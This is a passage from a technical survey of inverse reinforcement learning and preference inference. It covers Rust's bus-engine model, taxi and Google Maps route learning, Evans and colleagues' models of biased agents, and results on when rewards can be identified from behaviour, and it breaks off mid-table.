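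The soft equation also explains the difference between the three-route predictions. If each route has reward r and β = 1, the junction before routes 1 and 2 is worth r under ordinary Q-values but log(2eʳ) ≈ r + 0.69 under the soft equation. The higher value makes the splitting road twice as likely as route 3. Bayesian IRL assumes that the agent chooses noisily now but plans as if she will choose perfectly from the next step on, whereas the values in the causal entropy model account for her future noise.

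The soft equation treats noise as a benefit, though, which is strange if the noise consists of mistakes. Suppose a junction leads to one good road worth 0, and the council opens a second, bad road worth −3. With β = 1, a driver takes the bad road about 5 per cent of the time and loses 0.14 on average. Yet the soft value of the junction rises from 0 to 0.05, because any added option increases the log-sum. A driver who knew he was prone to mistakes would avoid that junction. Bayesian IRL ignores the danger and still values the junction at 0, while the soft equation makes it slightly more attractive than before.

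### Rust's bus engines

John Rust had published a model with the same equations in 1987. He studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher had to decide whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Older engines cost more to maintain and were more likely to break down, but new ones were expensive. Rust used ten years of monthly records for 104 buses to estimate the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal.

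Mileage alone couldn't explain the decisions, because Zurcher would sometimes replace one engine and keep another with the same mileage. Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things about each bus that the records didn't show, such as a mechanic's report of a strange noise. The reward for each action is R(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that Zurcher sees before he decides but the observer never sees. As in McFadden's model of single choices, independent extreme-value shocks lead to the logit rule, and the expected value of the best option is the log-sum. Carrying that value back from month to month gives the soft Bellman equation.

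Rawat and Rust show that the two models match term by term. The entropy bonus in the IRL version equals the average value of the hidden shocks when the agent responds to them optimally. The estimation methods are also alike, since Rust's algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation inside a search for the most likely parameters.

Economics and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) interpret the randomness in behaviour differently. In Rust's model, Zurcher chooses optimally, and his choices look random only because the observer can't see all of his rewards. Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy bonus as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes, although formally it makes the agent value randomness for its own sake. Rawat and Rust object that it isn't clear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) applies the economists'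 interpretation to car journeys in a large Brazilian city, using a model that includes maximum entropy IRL as a special case.

Zurcher's records can't show which interpretation is right, because both give the same probability for every decision. The economists' interpretation explains why an extra option has value, since an option that usually looks bad may be the best one on a particular day. But it assumes the shocks are independent from month to month, and an engine that makes a strange noise in March will probably still make it in April. Rawat and Rust call the independence assumption restrictive and say that economists adopt it mainly to make the computation manageable.

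### Taxis in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues (2008) tested the maximum entropy method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The data covered 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the trips that passed their quality checks, then used each model to predict the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

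| Model | Average share of the distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of the distance matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Logit rule with ordinary Q-values (best route under the learned costs) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

In the original paper, the route the model predicted shared an average of 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. Rawat and Rust misreport this as the model correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths. Only 53 per cent of trips matched over at least nine tenths of the distance. Predicting the fastest route already gave an average overlap of 72.4 per cent, so learning the drivers' preferences added about six percentage points.

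Maximum entropy's advantage over the step-by-step logit model was clearer in the probabilities. On average, it assigned nearly three times as much probability to the routes drivers took. The experiment could test only the model's predictions, because nobody had an independent measure of what the drivers wanted. The features left out the weather and the time of day, so if a driver avoided a road because it was always jammed at five o'clock, the model could represent this only as a dislike of that kind of road.

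### Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL, the Google Maps route-preference function, also learns from drivers' routes. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a method that combines several earlier ones by using the soft Bellman equation for a chosen number of steps, H, and then an ordinary search for the best route. Setting H to infinity gives maximum entropy, H = 1 gives the logit rule of Bayesian IRL, and H = 0 gives maximum margin planning. An intermediate H was slightly more accurate than all three, and *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports that it was 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy.

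In a test on car journeys in selected cities, describing the roads in more detail improved accuracy much more than changing the model of drivers' errors. With the most detailed reward function, the Bayesian logit rule predicted the exact route for 49.9 per cent of trips, maximum entropy for 50.1 per cent and the combined method for 50.3 per cent. With a simple linear reward, the Bayesian logit rule and maximum entropy both scored 45.2 per cent. Methods that make similar predictions may still infer different preferences, because the rewards each one learns can compensate for its treatment of noise.

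The reported 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality is a relative increase in the share of trips whose route exactly matched the one Google suggested, so it is another measure of prediction. For car journeys worldwide, this share rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent. The 24 per cent figure is for scooters, motorcycles and mopeds. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, and some of them presumably took a route because Google had suggested it. Barnes also mentions live experiments with users, which could come closer to testing whether people preferred the new routes, but gives no figures for them.

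One of Barnes's examples shows how a learned reward can improve predictions without representing a preference. Google Maps had classed a road in Nottingham as private because of a large gate, and sent drivers on a detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road. The algorithm placed a large positive reward on that stretch of road, which corrected the suggested route. The reward made up for an error in the map. The drivers knew the gate was open, and probably had no special liking for the road.

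## Evans and colleagues on ignorant and inconsistent agents, 2009 to 2016

Bayesian and maximum entropy methods allow only for random mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried to infer systematic errors and false beliefs together with preferences. Their method grew out of cognitive science, where researchers were using much the same mathematics to explain how people work out each other's goals.

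### Inferring a goal from a path

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) asked whether people do something like IRL in their heads. They told 16 volunteers they were watching intelligent aliens, each walking towards one of three goals on a grid with a wall in the middle. The animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. In the model, each step reduces the alien's utility in proportion to the step's length until the alien reaches its goal, and the alien chooses each step by the logit rule. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each goal.

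On some maps the wall had a gap. When an alien walked round the wall anyway, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have saved time by going through the gap. The model made the same inference, but a simpler rule based only on the alien's latest step did not.

Baker and colleagues ran two more experiments. In one, 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched an alien make several journeys and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between people's judgements and four versions of the model.

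| What the model assumes | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Next route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No version of the model was best in every experiment. The version with changing goals did well in the first two but badly in the third, where it treated a regular stop as a change of goal and predicted that more changes would follow at random.

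The fitted values of β matter more for learning preferences. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β = 2. Both models used the same paths, but under the fixed-goal model, a detour can only be noise. So a low estimate of β may mean that the agent is careless, or that the observer's model leaves out what the agent is doing.

### Inferring a preference from one choice

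Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested the same idea on single choices. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing a choice someone had made. About half the students saw choices between bags of sweets, and the rest saw choices between sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked sweet X or could tolerate shock X.

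The model adds up the utilities of the items in each bag and applies the logit rule to the totals. In one worked example, each sweet has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, so the average is 1.4. If someone takes X when she could have had A or B, the estimate for X rises to 1.56. If she takes a bag holding both X and A when the alternative was B alone, it rises only to 1.45, because she may have wanted A, or just more sweets.

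The rank correlation between the model and the students' average ranking was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. Jern and colleagues also tried ranking the choices by how likely each would be if X were the person's favourite, which gave a correlation of −0.51 for sweets. Someone who is offered only one bag is certain to take it, whatever she likes, so this method ranks a choice with no alternatives as strong evidence.

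A rival theory is that people use rules of thumb, such as counting how many items the person turned down. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp fitted a model with ten such features. On cards left out of the fitting, its average correlation was 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks. A version that penalised large weights reached 0.85 and 0.88, so for shocks it nearly matched the logit model. One feature alone fitted 21 of the 39 individual shock rankings better than the logit model did. The students also agreed less about shocks than about sweets. For sweets, 33 of 41 participants ranked the cards similarly enough to form a single cluster.

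The 2017 paper includes a case that had puzzled psychologists since a 1974 experiment by Newtson. Lee takes a bag containing X and A over a bag with B and C and a bag with D and E. Rachel takes X alone over C alone and E alone. Lee gave up more, which suggests that he likes X more than Rachel does, but he also got A, so he may like X less. Under the logit model, Rachel's preference for X comes out slightly stronger, and the people Jern and colleagues asked judged it the same way.

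They also tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. If Rachel always takes the best option, seeing her make the same choice again adds no information. Thirty people compared eight pairs of records that would be equally informative if the person always chose the best option. In some pairs, the records differed only in how often the person had repeated a choice. On average, participants judged one record in every pair to be stronger evidence, and it was always the one the logit model predicted. People therefore seem to expect some noise, but the experiments provide little evidence about what kind, because replacing the extreme-value shocks with bell-shaped ones left the correlations almost unchanged, at 0.97 and 0.90.

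These experiments tested how people infer preferences. They did not test whether those inferences were correct, because neither the aliens nor the sweet-choosers had any real preferences.

### Discounting that changes plans

Owain Evans had already worked on related models with cognitive scientists. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009), which Evans co-authored, modelled how an observer can tell whether one character is helping another to climb a hill or hindering it. *Learning Structured Preferences*, by Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, combined Bayesian inference with economists' utility functions and tested the result on adults. The aliens in Baker's mazes, however, always knew the whole map and never gave in to temptation. Evans and colleagues wanted to model agents who could be wrong about the world and could abandon their own plans.

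For the second kind of failure they used *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies a reward d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd),

where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments are a month further off, $100 after 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 after 31 days is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100 after all.

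An agent with an ordinary discount factor γ never reverses its preference this way. Delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies both values by γ³⁰, so their order stays the same. Evans and colleagues note in their conference slides that any non-exponential discounting makes an agent inconsistent over time.

Their model also gives each restaurant two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later, so that food can be tempting and regrettable. Suppose a doughnut gives +10 on arrival and −8 a step later, while a meal at a vegetarian cafe gives +2 and then +6. Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 2 in total and the cafe 8. Alice starts five steps from the doughnut shop and eight steps from the cafe, and the shop is on her way. With k = 1, the values at the start are

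doughnut: 10/6 − 8/7 = 0.52, and cafe: 2/9 + 6/10 = 0.82.

She sets out for the cafe, but the values change as she walks:

| Steps to the doughnut shop | Doughnut | Cafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.7 |

Two steps from the shop, she changes her mind, and at the door there is no contest. She eats the doughnut.

Evans and colleagues also keep the logit rule, so their agents make random errors. Discounting shrinks distant rewards and the gaps between them, so an agent with a fixed β chooses more randomly when the rewards are distant than when one is close. For example, if we treat each decision as a single choice with β = 1, Alice picks the cafe 57 per cent of the time at the start and the doughnut 99 per cent of the time at the door.

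### Naive and Sophisticated planners

Discounting alone doesn't determine what an agent will do, because her plan also depends on what she expects to do later. Evans and colleagues write the expected utility of action a in state s, at delay d, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action she expects to take there. She chooses her actual action with d = 0, with probability proportional to exp(β × EU).

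A *Naive* agent predicts a′ as if her future self will still measure delays from the present, so she uses a delay of d + 1. Alice, who is Naive, imagines at the start that she will compare 0.52 with 0.82 at the doughnut shop's door and walk on. A *Sophisticated* agent predicts a′ with the delay reset to zero, as it will be when she makes that choice. Beth has the same tastes as Alice but is Sophisticated, so she foresees comparing 6.0 with 1.7 and knows that she would go in.

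Evans and colleagues' map has another branch of the same doughnut chain nearer to the start. Someone who only wanted a doughnut would go there, so Alice's walk to the farther branch needs another explanation. Suppose the nearer branch is four steps away in the opposite direction. A doughnut there is worth 0.67 at the start, less than the 0.82 Alice expects from the cafe, so she still sets off for the cafe. Beth knows that if she takes the direct route to the cafe, she will end up with a doughnut worth only 0.52. But if there is a ten-step route to the cafe that avoids both doughnut shops, it is worth 0.68 to her, so she takes it. If that route were closed, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop.

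### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

An observer can now reason backwards from Alice's walk. Suppose he knows everything except c, the cafe's delayed reward, and ignores random errors. Alice preferred the cafe to the nearer doughnut shop at the start, so

2/9 + c/10 > 0.67, which means that c is more than about 4.4.

She gave in at the door, so

2/4 + c/5 < 6, which means that c is less than 27.5.

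She must like the cafe enough to set out for it, but not enough to keep walking when she reaches the doughnuts. An observer who assumed no discounting would have to attribute her walk to noise, because both branches would offer the same doughnut and the farther one would have no advantage.

The bounds depend on k, however, and shrink to about 1.3 and 1.7 when k = 0.1. Alice may like the cafe a lot and be very impatient, or like it a little and be slightly impatient, so an observer who knows neither quantity has to estimate them together.

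The agent's beliefs are also unknown. Evans and colleagues represent them as a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, which she updates by Bayes' theorem after each observation. She then averages expected utility over the states she thinks possible. Other researchers had already inferred the preferences of agents with false beliefs, and Evans and colleagues were mainly interested in combining false beliefs with other failings.

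Suppose Beth's longer route leads past a noodle shop, which is closed. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe when she found the door locked. If she was confident the noodle shop was open, the best explanation of her route is that she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of how much she likes them. Evans points out in *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* that the mere possibility of false beliefs makes preferences harder to infer. Even if Beth knows which shops are open, an observer who isn't sure that she knows can't rule out that she wanted noodles.

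The full method describes an agent by five things: her utilities U, her beliefs p(s), her impatience k, her noise level β and her type Y, which is Naive, Sophisticated or free of time inconsistency. Bayes' theorem gives

P(U, p(s), k, β, Y | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, p(s), k, β, Y) × P(U, p(s), k, β, Y).

Evans and colleagues treat all permitted values as equally likely at first, divide each range into a grid and calculate the probability of every combination. They write each agent as a short program in a language that handles the Bayesian calculation automatically, so a researcher can add a new bias by changing only the agent's program. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems.

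The new model can turn one of the four readings of Hanna's ten lunches into a prediction. Suppose her salad and doughnut have the same utilities as the cafe and the doughnut in the example, with k = 0.58 and β = 1. At the counter the salad is worth 5.80 and the doughnut 4.94, so she buys salad 70 per cent of the time, which matches her receipts. An observer who assumed only random error would estimate the gap in utility at 0.85, when the true gap without discounting is 6. If Hanna had to order one step in advance, she would choose salad about 80 per cent of the time. If instead she preferred salad a little and made random mistakes, ordering early would make no difference. A few weeks of early orders might therefore distinguish these two readings, which her receipts can't do.

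### Three experiments with human judges

Evans and colleagues compared their model with people's judgements about short walks like Alice's and Beth's. In the first experiment, 120 people each saw one of the two walks after seeing two earlier ones in which the same agent had gone efficiently to the vegetarian cafe. They knew the agent had accurate information. They rated four explanations, taken from the most common answers in a pilot study, on a scale from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's. Other explanations, such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk, scored lower. People already knew from the earlier walks that the agent liked the cafe, so the test favoured explanations based on temptation.

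The second experiment removed that help. People saw a single walk, had no information about the agent's tastes or knowledge, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". False beliefs and preferences now appeared more often than temptation. One person suggested that the agent didn't know about the closer doughnut shop, and another that the agent might prefer the second shop.

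The model also favoured false beliefs and preferences. Temptation explains these walks only if the utilities fall within a fairly narrow range, so the walks have a low probability under a vague hypothesis of temptation. Evans and colleagues report that the model's three leading explanations for both walks matched the participants'. There were only four categories and the fourth was "other", so the match in order is more informative than the match in which three explanations led.

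In the third experiment, Evans and colleagues showed 50 people the same agent on three occasions and asked directly about her preferences. She ate at the doughnut chain twice and at the cafe once, when she took Beth's long way round. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because only someone avoiding temptation has a good reason to take that detour, and 54 per cent of the participants also chose the cafe. An observer who counts choices, or assumes random errors, will instead conclude that she prefers doughnuts and that the trip to the cafe was a fluke.

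Both figures are close to one half. The researchers give a margin of 7 percentage points for the 54 per cent, so the range includes an even split. If each of the 50 people gave one answer, the usual formula for 95 per cent confidence gives a wider margin of about 14 points. The 59 per cent is also the model's probability that the cafe is her favourite, while the 54 per cent is the share of people who chose it. If all 50 people had agreed with the model's probability and picked the likelier option, all of them would have chosen the cafe.

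The result still counts against the theory that people simply infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most, since nearly everyone would then have said doughnuts. But 50 people guessing at random would have produced much the same result. The model's 0.59 also depends on its prior, and rises if the observer initially considers very noisy agents less likely.

### People as the standard of correctness

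Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard because they assumed people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations. That assumption is reasonable when judging someone walking past a doughnut shop, but people also make systematic errors about each other. Jern and colleagues mention a study by Orhun and Urminsky in which people's own attitudes to political candidates influenced their estimates of what other voters thought of them. A model that agreed perfectly with human judges would reproduce such errors. Evans and colleagues list two priorities for further work, finding an alternative to human judges and studying more realistic situations.

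Evans and colleagues also assume that Alice's undiscounted utilities are her preferences and that her discounting is a bias. Like Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's decision to side with the forward-looking self, this assumption can't be tested by observing her walk.

The researchers have to list the possible biases by hand. The tested model covers only false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, though their slides mention several others, including forgetting and limited ability to calculate. If Alice went to the farther doughnut shop out of habit, the model would have to attribute this to temptation, ignorance, a liking for that branch or noise. The list also leaves out the case where someone is still finding out which restaurant she likes, as in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Baker's fixed-goal model failed in the same way when it treated purposeful detours as noise.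 A longer list would help, but each new bias also gives the observer another way to explain the same behaviour.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, a summary of Evans's research grant, the goal was for AI systems to learn what people prefer by watching their real-world choices, but the published tests also used a tiny world, a few blocks of an imaginary town. A model with three restaurants has nine unknowns: two utilities for each restaurant, plus k, β and one belief. With ten possible values for each unknown, a full grid contains a billion agents, and the computer has to work out how each would plan. Adding another restaurant would multiply the number of agents by a hundred.

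A faster computer wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Beth may have taken her route to avoid temptation, because she likes noodles and wrongly believed the noodle shop was open, or through random error, and the model can only divide its probability among these explanations. Later work proved theorems about how much an observer who knows the right model can learn from the behaviour of non-exponential discounters. Dividing the probability is more useful to an assistant helping Beth than confidently choosing the wrong explanation, because it shows what to find out next. Here the assistant could ask her whether she knew that the noodle shop was closed.

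## What remains undetermined when the choice model is right, 1999 to 2026

An observer who doesn't know how someone makes mistakes can only divide his probability among several explanations, as Evans and colleagues' model did with Beth's detour. Suppose instead that he knows Hanna's β, her γ and the exact rule that leads from her wants to her choices, and that he can watch her for as long as he likes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that such an observer can learn an agent's policy exactly by counting how often it takes each action in each state. But infinitely many reward functions still fit that policy, and most of them are not trivial like the zero reward that troubled Ng and Russell.

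### Moving reward between today and tomorrow

The main source of this ambiguity first came up in a different problem. Programmers who train an agent by reinforcement often add bonus rewards to speed up learning, but a badly chosen bonus can change what the agent learns to do. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses avoid this. Their method, *potential shaping*, adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′, where h is any function that gives a number for each state.

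Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γh(s₁) − h(s₀)) + γ(γh(s₂) − h(s₁)) + γ²(γh(s₃) − h(s₂)) + …

Each h after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −h(s₀) remains. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and no agent can gain extra reward by looping through the same states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the task ends, setting h to zero in the final states is enough. The Q-value of every action in state s falls by h(s), so the gaps between actions stay the same. A perfect maximiser, an agent who follows the logit rule and one who follows the soft Bellman equation all behave as before. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the rewards for moves between states preserves optimal behaviour in every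 environment.

An observer, however, can't tell whether the reward he has inferred contains such a bonus. If he assigns one reward to each state-action pair, the bonus is γE[h(s′)] − h(s), where E averages over the possible next states.

Suppose Hanna arrives at the canteen either energetic or sluggish. A salad leaves her energetic the next day and a doughnut leaves her sluggish. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Under the first reward function below, she simply likes salad more. The second adds potential shaping to the first, with h = −2 for energetic and 0 for sluggish.

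| | Salad, energetic | Doughnut, energetic | Salad, sluggish | Doughnut, sluggish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes salad more | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Likes doughnuts more, but enjoys feeling energetic | 1.05 | 2 | −0.95 | 0 |

Under the second function, the doughnut is the nicer lunch by 0.95. But feeling energetic tomorrow is worth 2, which is discounted to 1.8 today, so salad is better overall by 0.85. Hanna buys salad 70 per cent of the time in either case.

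Now her office starts an exercise class that leaves everyone energetic the next day, whatever they ate. If she buys salad because she likes it more than doughnuts, she still buys it 70 per cent of the time. If she bought it for the energy, that reason is gone and she buys it only 28 per cent of the time. An assistant planning her lunches should order salad in the first case and doughnuts in the second, but it can't determine which case applies from her lunches before the class, however many it observed.

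Ng and colleagues' bonus would have remained harmless after the change, because it depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The observer's version has the old transition probabilities built in. Letting the inferred reward depend on the next state doesn't solve the problem, because it introduces another freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this *S′-redistribution* in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The commuter at the bus stop gets −1 for waiting five minutes, and the bus comes half the time. A reward of 0 when it comes and −2 when it doesn't has the same average, so she would behave the same way. If buses became more frequent, waiting would become more attractive under both rewards, but more so under the second, because the average penalty for each wait would also shrink.

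Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping and S′-redistribution account for all the ambiguity when the agent follows either the logit rule or the soft Bellman equation. In the environment where the observer collected the data, all the remaining candidates therefore rank every possible policy in the same order, so an assistant working there can use any of them. They also prove that this guarantee fails if the transition probabilities or γ change even slightly.

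Small changes can have this much effect because h can be as large as we like. If h is −200 for energetic instead of −2, the second reward function still fits Hanna's lunches perfectly. But a tiny change, such as a doughnut leaving her energetic one time in a hundred, is then enough to lower her predicted share of salads to 28 per cent. Small changes therefore matter less than the theorem suggests if the observer can rule out such large rewards.

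### A reward that fits any behaviour

Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward function that fits the policy π of an agent who follows the soft Bellman equation. Choose any function v that gives a number for each state, and set

R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

This can be checked by adding the discounted value of the next state to the reward, which gives Q(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s). Applying the logit rule to these Q-values returns π, and their log-sum returns v. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. With 20 states and 5 actions, for example, the policy supplies 80 of the 100 numbers needed, and an observer has to guess the other 20.

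The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward (1/β) log π(a|s). For Hanna this is −0.36 for salad and −1.20 for a doughnut. Such a reward exists for any policy that gives every action some chance, including that of someone who chooses lunch by rolling a loaded die. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the person follows the model, or that the inferred reward resembles what she wants. This reward also gives every state a value of zero, whatever the transition probabilities are, so it predicts that she will behave as she did before even if those probabilities change.

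A reward's fit to the observed behaviour is informative only when the observer restricts which rewards he considers, because then he might fail to find one that fits. For example, he could require the reward to be a weighted sum of a few features, or to depend only on the state.

### Why noise can help

If an agent follows the logit rule with a known β, an observer can calculate the gap between two actions' Q-values from the odds of choosing each, whereas a perfect maximiser's choices show only which action is best. Suppose the canteen adds soup. If Hanna never made mistakes and liked salad best, she would buy it every day, and an observer could not tell whether she preferred soup or doughnuts. If she buys salad 70 per cent of the time, soup 20 and doughnuts 10, the observer can infer that soup beats doughnuts by ln 2, or 0.69, so an assistant would know to order soup when the salad sells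 out. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless there is only one state with two actions, some reward functions have exactly the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

The size of these gaps depends on the shape of the noise. If Hanna's shocks followed a normal distribution with the same spread as the extreme-value shocks, a 70 per cent share would imply a gap of 0.95 instead of 0.85. For an option she chooses once in a thousand times, the gap would be 5.6 instead of 6.9. The assumption therefore matters most for the options she rarely chooses, which are also those an assistant most needs to avoid.

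### Predictions that survive

Skalse and colleagues suggest judging ambiguity by how the reward will be used. The ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question being asked.

Some questions about new conditions pass this test. Suppose the canteen subsidises salad by an amount worth 0.5 to Hanna. Both reward functions in the table predict that her share of salads will rise to 79 per cent. They agree because adding the same known amount to two rewards that differ by potential shaping leaves that difference unchanged, and the subsidy doesn't change the transitions.

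Some other questions can't be answered from her choices even though the transitions stay the same. If the canteen starts selling half-size doughnuts that are half as rewarding, the first function still predicts 70 per cent salad, because it gives the doughnut a reward of zero. The second predicts 84 per cent on energetic days and 65 per cent on sluggish ones. The observer needs to know the actual level of the doughnut's reward to predict the effect of halving it, and her choices don't reveal that.

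### An action whose reward is known

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one reference action, or anchor, in every state. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to calculate differences in value between actions from choice probabilities. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that these differences determine the remaining rewards if the researcher knows the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor and the anchor's reward.

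Cao and colleagues' formula shows why this works. If a₀ is the anchor, rearranging the formula gives

v(s) = R(s,a₀) − (1/β) log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a₀) v(s′).

The observer knows everything here except v, which has exactly one solution because γ is less than 1. He can then use the formula to compute all the other rewards.

Suppose he sets Hanna's reward for a doughnut to zero in both states. Then v is about 12 in each, and the reward for salad is 0.85 in each, which is the first row of the table. But if she actually enjoys feeling energetic, a doughnut on an energetic day is worth 2, and he has chosen the wrong row. Fixing the reward in one state would have been a harmless choice of zero point, but fixing it in every state is a claim about what Hanna wants that he can't test from her lunches. The assumption is safer when outside evidence supports it, for example when the action is closing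 a shop for good, after which the owner earns nothing from it.

### Several environments

Watching the same person under different conditions is another remedy, as the exercise class suggests. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity covers changes of unit and zero point, which do not affect behaviour in any environment. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two rewards produce the same behaviour in the environments observed so far, and further experiments can remove it.

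They assume a perfect maximiser whose reward depends only on the state and isn't the same everywhere. The experimenter can choose any transition probabilities and sees the agent's whole policy each time. To find the best state, he pairs the states up and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each experiment eliminates half the candidates. He finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, he then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds to find where the agent switches. The lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam fixed the utility of Bangkok in the same way, but here he can test all the states at once. The number of experiments grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of one hundredth of the reward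 range, about 27 are enough.

Experimenters can move the walls of a maze, but they can't make a mouse jump from one corner to another. For this case, Amin and Singh choose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. In their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even for the best version of Ng and Russell's method they tried.

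Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify a noisy agent's reward function. The agent must follow the soft Bellman equation with a known β and have the same reward function in both environments, and the transitions or discount factors must differ sufficiently. If a reward function then fits both policies, it is unique up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this can fail. If shaping with one potential in the first environment changes the reward exactly as shaping with another potential does in the second, an observer can't tell from the two policies whether that change is part of the true reward.

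Hanna's exercise class passes the test. If she still chooses salad 70 per cent of the time, she likes salad more, and if that falls to 28 per cent, she was choosing it for the energy. A smaller change would also be enough in theory, but hardly in practice. If the only change were that doughnuts now left her energetic one time in a hundred, the two functions in the table would predict salad shares of 70.1 and 69.7 per cent, and it would take tens of thousands of lunches to tell which function was right.

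This remedy assumes that Hanna's reward function stays the same. If exercise makes her crave sugar, she will buy more doughnuts after the class starts, and the observer may conclude that she had only ever eaten salad for the energy. He can tell that something has changed if no single reward function fits her behaviour in both environments. This check requires a second environment because, if the reward is unrestricted, some reward function will always fit her behaviour in just one.

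A deadline, like a second environment, can help identify the reward. As the deadline approaches, the agent's choices depend less on future rewards and more on immediate ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this change in policy can determine the reward up to a constant. Their proof requires that the reward stay the same over time, that the observer know what each final state is worth, and that the agent's possible paths be varied enough.

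### Choosing where to watch

If demonstrations are hard to obtain, the observer's choice of environments matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to choose environments from a fixed list. The algorithm first takes each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it always chooses the environment where a demonstration is expected to add the most to what it has already learned.

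The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the soft Bellman equation with a known β. After the first phase, the worst loss from using the learned reward in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, however long the list is. In an environment that isn't on the list, there may be an additional error that no number of demonstrations can remove. This error comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour there but nowhere on the list, and it is zero if there are no such aspects. An observer can therefore trust some predictions about new environments without determining the whole reward function.

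Villin and colleagues tested the algorithm on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, then measured its worst loss across 1,000 new environments. They used one kind of list in which the environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, and another in which some were much more alike than others.

| How the method chose environments | Worst loss × 100, evenly varied list | Worst loss × 100, unevenly varied list |
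| --- | --- | --- |
| Most informative from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
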